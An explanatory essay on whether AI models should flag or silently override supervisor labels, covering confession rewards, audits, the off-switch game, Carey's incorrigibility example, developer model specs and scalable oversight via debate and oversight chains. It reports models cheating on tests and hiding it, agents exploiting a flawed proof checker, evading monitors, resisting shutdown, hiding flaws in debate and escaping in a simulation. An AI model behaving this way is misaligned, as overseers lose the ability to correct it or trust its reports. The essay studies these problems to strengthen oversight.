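In its 2025 research on "confessions", OpenAI tried to avoid penalizing models for disclosure. After the model answers, it writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

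In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher, because the 4.4% is calculated over all cases, including those in which the model behaved well.

If this method were applied to flags, a model would no longer give up the reward s when it disputes a label. It could submit the answer that matches the label, collect the usual reward, and report separately that it thinks the label is wrong. But someone still has to grade the report. A grader may be able to check whether a model followed an instruction from what it did. To grade a flag, the grader has to decide whether the supervisor's label is wrong, which is the original dispute, and a weak grader will reward the model for guessing the verdict, as a weak arbiter does.

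Separate rewards may also affect each other, because they train the same network. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes one way this could happen, in which a reward for a model's final answer also reinforces the reasoning that the answer depends on. If the main reward is for matching labels, training could favour reasoning that plays down doubts about them, and the model might then have little doubt left to report.

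Baum (2026) makes a related argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Training that rewards an agent for success and penalises it for violations that an imperfect monitor detects can favour motivated reasoning, even when nobody scores the reasoning itself.

### Leaving flags out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to neither reward nor penalize flags. Google does something similar with its monitoring systems. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a safety report in which the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what they find to repair faulty training environments.

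A developer could treat flags the same way, using them to correct labels but never to score the model. Some feedback would remain, because when an arbiter upholds a flag, the model's answer becomes the new label and the next round of training rewards it. A model that argued successfully for a wrong answer would still be rewarded in that round. The developer could weaken this feedback by keeping the model's written arguments out of training, or by having a second arbiter check the changed labels without seeing those arguments.

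Leaving flags unrewarded also doesn't ensure that a model will raise them. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports on 100 Gemini agents working together on mathematics problems. Google DeepMind had told them not to cheat and given them a channel for reporting faults. One agent found a flaw that made the checking program accept false proofs. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 refused, and some of those who refused reported the others. The refusals are encouraging, but a developer relying on flags would want a much smaller share of agents to use a flaw without reporting it.

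### Capping flags or auditing silence

A cap on flags limits reviewers' workload, but it doesn't make the model choose its flags more honestly. Suppose the model in the table may flag only 500 labels and is rewarded for each upheld flag, with no penalty for rejected ones. It gets the most reward by taking all 500 from the group in which it is right 95% of the time, because those flags are the most likely to be upheld. Only 8,425 of the final labels would then be correct. It would be better to let the model report every dispute and cap the number of reviews, so that the developer chooses which disputes to examine.

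Random audits of unflagged labels can reveal whether a model is withholding flags. About 6% of the unflagged labels are wrong if the model flags all 2,000 of its disputes, compared with 20% if it flags none. A reliable auditor who checked 200 unflagged labels would find about 12 errors in the first case and 40 in the second.

Adding a penalty to these audits could make flagging the better choice, but the penalty would have to be large. With the weak arbiter described at the start, a model that is 90% sure a label is wrong loses 0.76 on average by flagging it. If the developer audits one unflagged label in 20, the penalty for leaving a wrong label unflagged has to be about 17 to offset that loss. That is more than five times the penalty for a rejected flag, so lowering the penalty for rejection would be gentler.

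Such a penalty also falls on honest mistakes, because a model may stay silent when it does not know the label is wrong. The developer can distinguish these mistakes from deliberate silence by recording the model's answer before it sees the label. If that answer differs from the label and the model raises no flag, the developer can see the omission without knowing the correct answer. This check takes little extra work, and it makes the list of disputes depend less on whether the model reports them. It works best if the developer uses it only for measurement. Penalising every mismatch would reward the model for predicting the label in its first answer, and the disagreement would disappear from the record.

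Baum doubts that better monitoring can solve the underlying problem, because further training can also make a model better at evading the monitor. A model that can tell tests from ordinary work may follow the rules only in the tests. An audit of unflagged cases should therefore draw them at random from ordinary work after the model has answered, so that nothing in a case shows it will be checked.

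## Is it ever right for a model to override a supervisor it believes mistaken?

When a model flags a supervisor's label, the label stays in place until an arbiter rules on it. A wrong label can do harm in the meantime, and some decisions can't wait for a review. The arbiter may also reject a correct flag, as the British mammography arbiters sometimes did. If the model is right in 75% of disputes, as in the running example, overriding every disputed label corrects three errors for each one it introduces.

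The trouble with this argument is that the model can't tell which of its overrides are bad. A model with a misconception will be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge or poor judgement in the model. The harmful values may be subtle, and a model that has them would use them to judge its supervisor's labels.

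Reporting also lets the supervisor learn, as the physicists did when disputed answers led them to mistakes in their own derivations.

Silently overriding a supervisor also obscures who is accountable for the decision. A taxpayer can demand reasons from a tax official, and a court can overrule that official. If software has silently changed the official's decision, the taxpayer will be demanding reasons from someone who didn't make it.

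### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the choice between acting and asking as a small mathematical problem, to find out when a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much good or harm it would do to a person. The robot's aim is to do what is best for that person. It has three options:

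- Take the action without asking.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In a labelling dispute, acting means replacing the supervisor's label, asking means raising a flag, and switching off means leaving the label alone.

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −3. Then:

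value of acting alone = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

value of asking a perfect human = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The perfect human allows the action when it helps and blocks it when it would do harm. A human who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

value of asking this human = 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.52

If the human is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 0.8 − 1.4e. This stays above 0.2 until e reaches about 43%, so the robot should ask even a human who is wrong 40% of the time.

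Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfect human is never worse for a robot than acting alone. Asking is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. If the robot is already certain that the action is good, the human has nothing to add, and any chance of human error makes asking the worse choice. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

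Their own model of human error is more generous than a flat 20%. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−value / β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 1, the person would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the harmful one only 5% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 0.56, although this person makes slightly more mistakes overall than the one who errs 20% of the time. The assumption that people make costlier mistakes less often suits someone who can see what is at stake, but it suits the mammography arbiters less well because the cancers they missed looked harmless to them.

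When it analyses human error, *The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both assumptions and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Neither version penalizes the robot for waiting. In the worked case, asking the human who errs 20% of the time beats acting alone by 0.32, so a delay would have to do more harm than that to justify acting first.

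### When one kind of mistake is worse

Under the equal-stakes break-even rule, flagging would beat overriding in the worked case only if the arbiter were right more than 80% of the time. But a wrong override in this case does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, so 57% is enough.

The table keeps the 80% chance of a gain of 1 and changes only the loss.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Value of acting alone | Best choice without asking | Asking is best if the human is right more than |
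|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.6 | Act | 80% |
| 3 | 0.2 | Act | 57% |
| 4 | 0 | Either | 50% |
| 10 | −1.2 | Leave the label alone | 71% |

In the last row, asking is better than acting, but leaving the label alone is better still. The possible loss is so large that the model should not risk an unreliable arbiter approving a disastrous change. Asking is most valuable when acting and leaving the label alone are about equally good.

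The difference is large in the running example, where the model is right in 1,500 of 2,000 disputes. Suppose an arbiter is right 60% of the time. Overriding every disputed label corrects 1,500 labels and replaces 500 that were already correct, while the arbiter corrects 900 and replaces 200 that were already correct. If every mistake counts the same, overriding has a net gain of 1,000 and the arbiter has a net gain of 700. If replacing a correct label does three times as much harm as leaving a wrong one, overriding gains 1,500 − 1,500 = 0 and the arbiter gains 900 − 600 = 300.

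Unequal stakes can also favour overriding. Suppose a correct override gains 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, as when a supervisor has marked a dangerous item as safe and rechecking it takes little effort. If the model still has an 80% chance of being right, it should ask an arbiter only if the arbiter is right more than 92% of the time.

A developer has to know, for each type of label, whether it is worse to keep a wrong label or to change a correct one. The instruction "be cautious" isn't enough, because caution may mean keeping the label in one case and changing it in another.

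### What blind obedience costs

In the off-switch game, the human makes only one decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can follow each order or do something else. It doesn't know how much the person cares about each feature of the result, such as speed or comfort, and has to infer this from the orders. The researchers measure what the person gains from the robot's independence:

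autonomy advantage = average value of the robot's choices − average value of following the orders

If the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a bad order. In simulations, the robot disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes gained more in the long run from a robot that could disobey, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

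This is a good argument against having models copy every label, but a weaker one against flags, because Milli and colleagues' robot can only obey or silently do something else. A model that leaves the label in place and reports the dispute gives up some of the advantage of autonomy, but it can regain it if an arbiter upholds the flag.

The result also changes when the robot misunderstands what the person cares about. If the robot's model includes features that don't matter to the person, the robot obeys more than it otherwise would and still does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out features that do matter, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys.

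One of the paper's examples, adapted here to coffee, shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot describes each coffee only by its size and strength. A small weak coffee scores −1 on both, a medium one scores 0, and a large strong one scores +1. The robot assumes the person has a fixed liking or dislike for more of each. Whatever weights it gives to size and strength, the medium coffee never scores higher than both of the others. A person who orders a medium will never get one, because the robot cannot represent a preference for something in between.

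A labelling model could make the same kind of mistake. If it judges replies only by accuracy and detail, it may treat a labeller's preference for a gentle reply to a grieving user as an error.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its own model could have explained. If the model fails to explain too many, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this did better than unrestricted independence when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

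### When a confident model is wrong

A model can also fail to ask because it is overconfident. In the worked case, if the model estimates a 99% chance that it is right when the true figure is 80%, it values acting alone at 0.96 and asking the human who errs 20% of the time at about 0.79, so it acts. In fact, acting alone is worth 0.2 and asking is worth 0.52. At 99% confidence, the model would ask only a human who errs less than 3% of the time.

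Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a model can be uncertain and still refuse to defer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a model tries to serve goals that only the human knows. Carey supposes that a programmer has made a mistake in how the model represents those goals.

In Carey's game, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so the robot calculates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know which value is right, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to obey, because both are more than 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

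The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The payoff in any other case is at most 2, so the person would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it.

Carey then considers a robot that programmers have forced to obey a shutdown order. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward leads even a working robot to shut itself down, and a reward that exactly makes up for the loss fails if the robot can gain anything by bypassing the switch.

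The test for missing features has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the person order the good action ten times, concludes that it predicts the orders perfectly, and then carries out the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, and that one more uncertain than the evidence justifies isn't much use. They also point out that their robot learns about the person's goals only from the off switch. With other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Language models have many such sources, so a capable model may be less willing to wait for a ruling than the game suggests.

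Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown mechanism that keeps working when the rest of the system has errors. Developers could handle labels the same way, by having a simple program outside the model record disputes and giving the model no permission to edit labels.

### Overriding with permission

A model's accuracy is a better reason for the developer to set a rule allowing overrides than for the model to decide on them itself. If reviewers have checked a sample of disputes and found the model right in 95% of those of one type, the developer can let its answer stand in such cases and keep a log. This corrects as many labels as the model would by overriding them on its own authority, and the developer can withdraw the permission if a later audit finds more errors.

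That leaves urgent cases that no rule covers. Suppose a nurse has marked a dose as safe, the model calculates that it is ten times too high, and nobody answers the alarm. If the model can pause the pump, it should probably pause it and keep trying to reach someone. An overdose is likely to be much worse than a short delay, and the nurse can restart the pump. This assumes the delay is harmless, which wouldn't be true of every drug.

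Here the model has overridden its supervisor openly. Quietly correcting the dose might protect the patient just as well, but the nurse would learn nothing and nobody would know to check the model's calculation. Urgency can justify acting before a person has decided, but it is hard to think of a case where it justifies hiding the action afterwards. If the supervisor is acting in bad faith, the model can report to someone else.

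### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each written rules on how their models should treat human control. All three oppose secret resistance, but they differ on how far a model should go in reporting its disagreement.

In its outline of the constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude "should not undermine humans’ ability to oversee and correct its values and behavior". Correcting a model's values normally means retraining it, so the rule applies during training as well as in use. Claude may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in work it finds abhorrent, but it may not resist correction by lying or sabotage.

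*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a related passage on tasks that Claude only partly completes. Claude should make clear that it is holding back, as a "transparent conscientious objector", but it doesn't have to explain why. The passage rules out the kind of undisclosed poor work that OpenAI found in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. However, if Claude gives no reasons for objecting, an arbiter has little to check.

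OpenAI's rules come closest to requiring models to flag disagreement. On 29 October 2026, the company updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The new version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that models should also flag evidence of misalignment or weakened oversight, and any disagreement with people's decisions.

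The same article quotes OpenAI's reason for not letting a model act on its private view of what someone "really" wants. Such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A model may point out what a person has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI applies this to instructions from users, developers and OpenAI itself.

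The rule holds even when breaking it would help. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a model booking a business trip within a $4,000 limit that the user has approved. The model must not exceed the limit, even if doing so would be in the user's interest.

Under the Model Spec, a model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task appears to be a simulation or part of a training run. A model that tampered with a data set therefore couldn't use the excuse that it seemed to be in a test. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included the principle that people should control "how AI behaviors are shaped", and thezvi reports that this part hasn't changed.

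Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts more weight on obedience. It starts from the principle that "People matter more than AI". According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, models must not resist correction or shutdown, or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and they must fail a task they can't finish without breaking a rule. A reviewer who can read the reasoning may discover a disagreement, but the article doesn't mention any duty for the model to flag it.

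These statements describe what the companies want, but their models may behave differently. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the updated Model Spec. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft hasn't started training on its code of conduct and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

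The published accounts of these rules describe no procedure for disputing an individual training label. OpenAI's instruction to flag disagreements could apply to a model that audits a data set, since such a model can write a report, but ordinary training has no step for recording an objection.

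## Does human arbitration still work once models surpass human ability?

Suppose a model improves until it is right in 99% of its disputes with a supervisor. An arbiter would then have to be right more than 99% of the time to improve accuracy. Across 2,000 disputes, silently overriding the supervisor would produce 1,980 correct answers. An arbiter who is right 95% of the time would produce 1,900, which is 80 more errors.

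People might still want an arbiter for other reasons, which don't require the same accuracy.

One use of arbitration is to find systematic faults in the model. Suppose the model's 20 remaining errors all come from misreading children's doses, and 25 of the disputes concern children's doses. An arbiter who is right 80% of the time, and doesn't share the model's misreading, would reject about 17 of those 25 flags. In a group of 25 disputes where the model is always right, the same arbiter would reject about five. The developer couldn't rely on any single ruling, but could use the difference between the groups to decide where to investigate. An arbiter who is right only 60% of the time would reject about 14 flags in the first group and 10 in the second, which are too close to tell apart in groups this small.

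Another reason to keep human arbitration is to settle questions of value. A model may predict better than any doctor how many cancers a lower screening threshold would find and how many false alarms it would cause, but its predictions don't determine how many false alarms are acceptable. To decide that, the arbiter only has to understand the options well enough to choose between them.

People may also want to keep authority over decisions even when this reduces accuracy. In the example, having them rule on every dispute produces 80 extra errors, which may be acceptable if wrongly overriding a label does much more harm than wrongly keeping one. But an arbiter who can't assess the flags at all has little real authority, because they can only approve or refuse blindly.

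Better tools can also make the arbiter more accurate. How much they help depends on whether a machine can check the disputed answer, experts can check it with effort, or nobody agrees on how to check it.

### Disputes a machine can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a printed version would be far too long for a human to check. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

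A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that the proof builds on. The communities confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
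3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, and two of those come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Only the first of these depends on a person's mathematical judgement, and that judgement concerns the statement, not the 17 million lines that prove it. The people who vetted the statement didn't need to be able to find or even follow the proof.

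Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how Lean's kernel accepted a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Developers have fixed both bugs. Using two checkers is still safer than using one, since a false proof has to exploit a flaw in each, but only if people keep both up to date.

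A check also covers only what someone has written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error. The post warns that AI-generated code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and that nobody had yet run such tests systematically on the OpenAI papers.

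The code may also prove the theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The theorem is still proved if the Lean statement is right, but an arbiter can't determine whether the written argument is valid by running the code. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still agree on what one statement means, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis.

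Developers are starting to use the same methods on software. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to write a specification of how the program should behave. A machine can then settle a dispute over whether the program ever writes outside its own memory, but not over whether it does what the customer wanted if the two sides disagree about what that was.

Arbitration already works far beyond human ability when people have stated the claim precisely, but people may learn little from the ruling. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge on presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

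### Disputes that experts can check with effort

Chandra and colleagues collected physics problems that had definite answers but no proof checker. They estimated that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field longer. GPT-6 Astra solved them for less than $3 each on average.

The researchers made disagreements easy to notice by asking for numbers. One contributor had asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. Two correct formulas can look very different, so the researchers added values for quantities such as the axion's mass and speed and asked for the resulting rate. A grader could then see that two answers differed without following either derivation. The experts still had to go back to their solutions to find out which was wrong.

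The experts found their own mistakes this way, so an arbiter can settle some disputes with a model more capable than they are if the model's answer prompts them to look again. But there were only a few such disputes, and rechecking only the answers that didn't match would have missed any errors the experts and the model shared.

Astra's objections weren't always right either. Without web search, it solved 46 of the 50 problems and wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible. It solved both when it could search the web. An arbiter who had accepted those objections would have thrown out two sound problems.

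Expert time is the main limit. If each recheck took a day, 2,000 disputes would occupy one physicist for more than eight working years.

### Breaking a dispute into small questions

Debate could reduce this work by narrowing a dispute to one small point that a person can check, as in the earlier holiday and prime number examples.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of such an exchange the judge has to read. In their main method, called cross-examination, one model writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of s simple logical operations, each with two inputs, then:

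bits the judge has to read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits (yes-or-no values). Twenty give the location of the disputed step, and the other three are its result and two inputs. Doubling the number of operations adds only one bit.

The proof assumes that both models have unlimited computing power, so the second can find any false step. Nobody has yet tested whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

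### When nobody can find the flaw

Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. It can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one must be false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, an opponent who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. If the opponent picks wrong, the judge examines a true step and may conclude that the argument is sound.

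This isn't only a theoretical worry. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments appeared without prompting in an earlier experiment. Their own protocol changes what each debater has to do:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
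4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

The prover now has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, the prover can't do this and the estimator wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

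The drawback is that a correct argument can lose. The protocol requires an argument to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't overturn its conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If the estimator gives each step a 99% probability, the conclusion has a probability of about 37%. Raising each step to 99.9% raises the conclusion to about 90%. A model could lose a dispute over a wrong label because its correct argument was unstable in this way, and the wrong label would stand.

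The first version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### How many judgements this takes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The first model splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second model can either choose a subclaim to examine or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first model loses.

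In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. The first model says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most a half, so the model has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. When the second model picks a paper at random from the supposed two-thirds, its chance of finding a misdescribed one is therefore at least:

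(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the first model had counted 50 of 99 papers as supporting the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result. The second model might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol rejects the argument as too sensitive.

Often a person can't judge the chosen paper directly either, so the models have to split that question again. With a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 runs, each ending with one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take about 970,000 human judgements.

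Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only collect people's judgements and has no information about how they reach them. The earlier figure of 23 bits is much lower because everyone in that setting knows the rules of the calculation, and the second model can always find the false step.

Both results also assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading debates, but the questions required little reasoning.

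### A chain of overseers

A third approach is to have people oversee a model they can still judge, have that model oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

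chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill at each game, as overseer or opponent, rose with the general rating. They used these lines to estimate how likely a chain was to succeed if its final model was 400 general points above the first overseer.

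| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than guessing between two sides. All four figures are already based on the best number of stages, and the chances fall further as the final model gets stronger.

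Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. The table below applies the formula to a 400-point general gap, assuming game skill rises point for point with general ability. In the second column, players of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the third, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

| Stages | Evenly matched | Overseer has the advantage |
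|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain of overseers therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then too many stages reduce the chance of success. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks where overseers start with an advantage and benefit more than their opponents from greater ability. In their debates, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more from greater ability, though mainly because stronger models were better at writing working backdoors, not at hiding them.

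The percentages aren't forecasts for current systems. The models date from 2025 or earlier and misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next.

That last assumption may be too optimistic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* warns that models could pass their blind spots on to the models they help train. Every overseer in the chain could then miss the same fault, and a person checking only the first model would see no sign of it.

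### Disputes with no agreed test

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. They are concerned with tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, is a co-author.

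Bowkis and colleagues object that splitting such a question may leave parts that are still matters of judgement. One part might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. Experts can disagree about this after reading the same evidence, so a debate that ends there gives the arbiter nothing definite to check. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is the case.

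The arbiter also has to combine the parts into an overall judgment. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions, because the copies have the same weights and training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no good way to handle these correlated errors.

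Training on human approval adds to the problem, since the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Models may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, a model names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually an argument may depend on concepts that no person understands, and then even a careful reviewer couldn't find the error.

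In many sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this, because a model wrongly judged safe could be released before anyone finds the error.

No experiment has shown that arbitration improves accuracy in disputes over questions that no expert can answer, and it is hard to see how one could do so directly, because nobody has the right answers to score it against. Researchers have proposed two substitutes. One is to give non-experts questions that only experts can judge, and see which methods bring them closer to the experts' answers. The other is to test methods on finished research projects too recent to be in the model's training data. Success on either would be encouraging, but a developer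 would still have to assume that the method keeps working when even experts don't know the answer.
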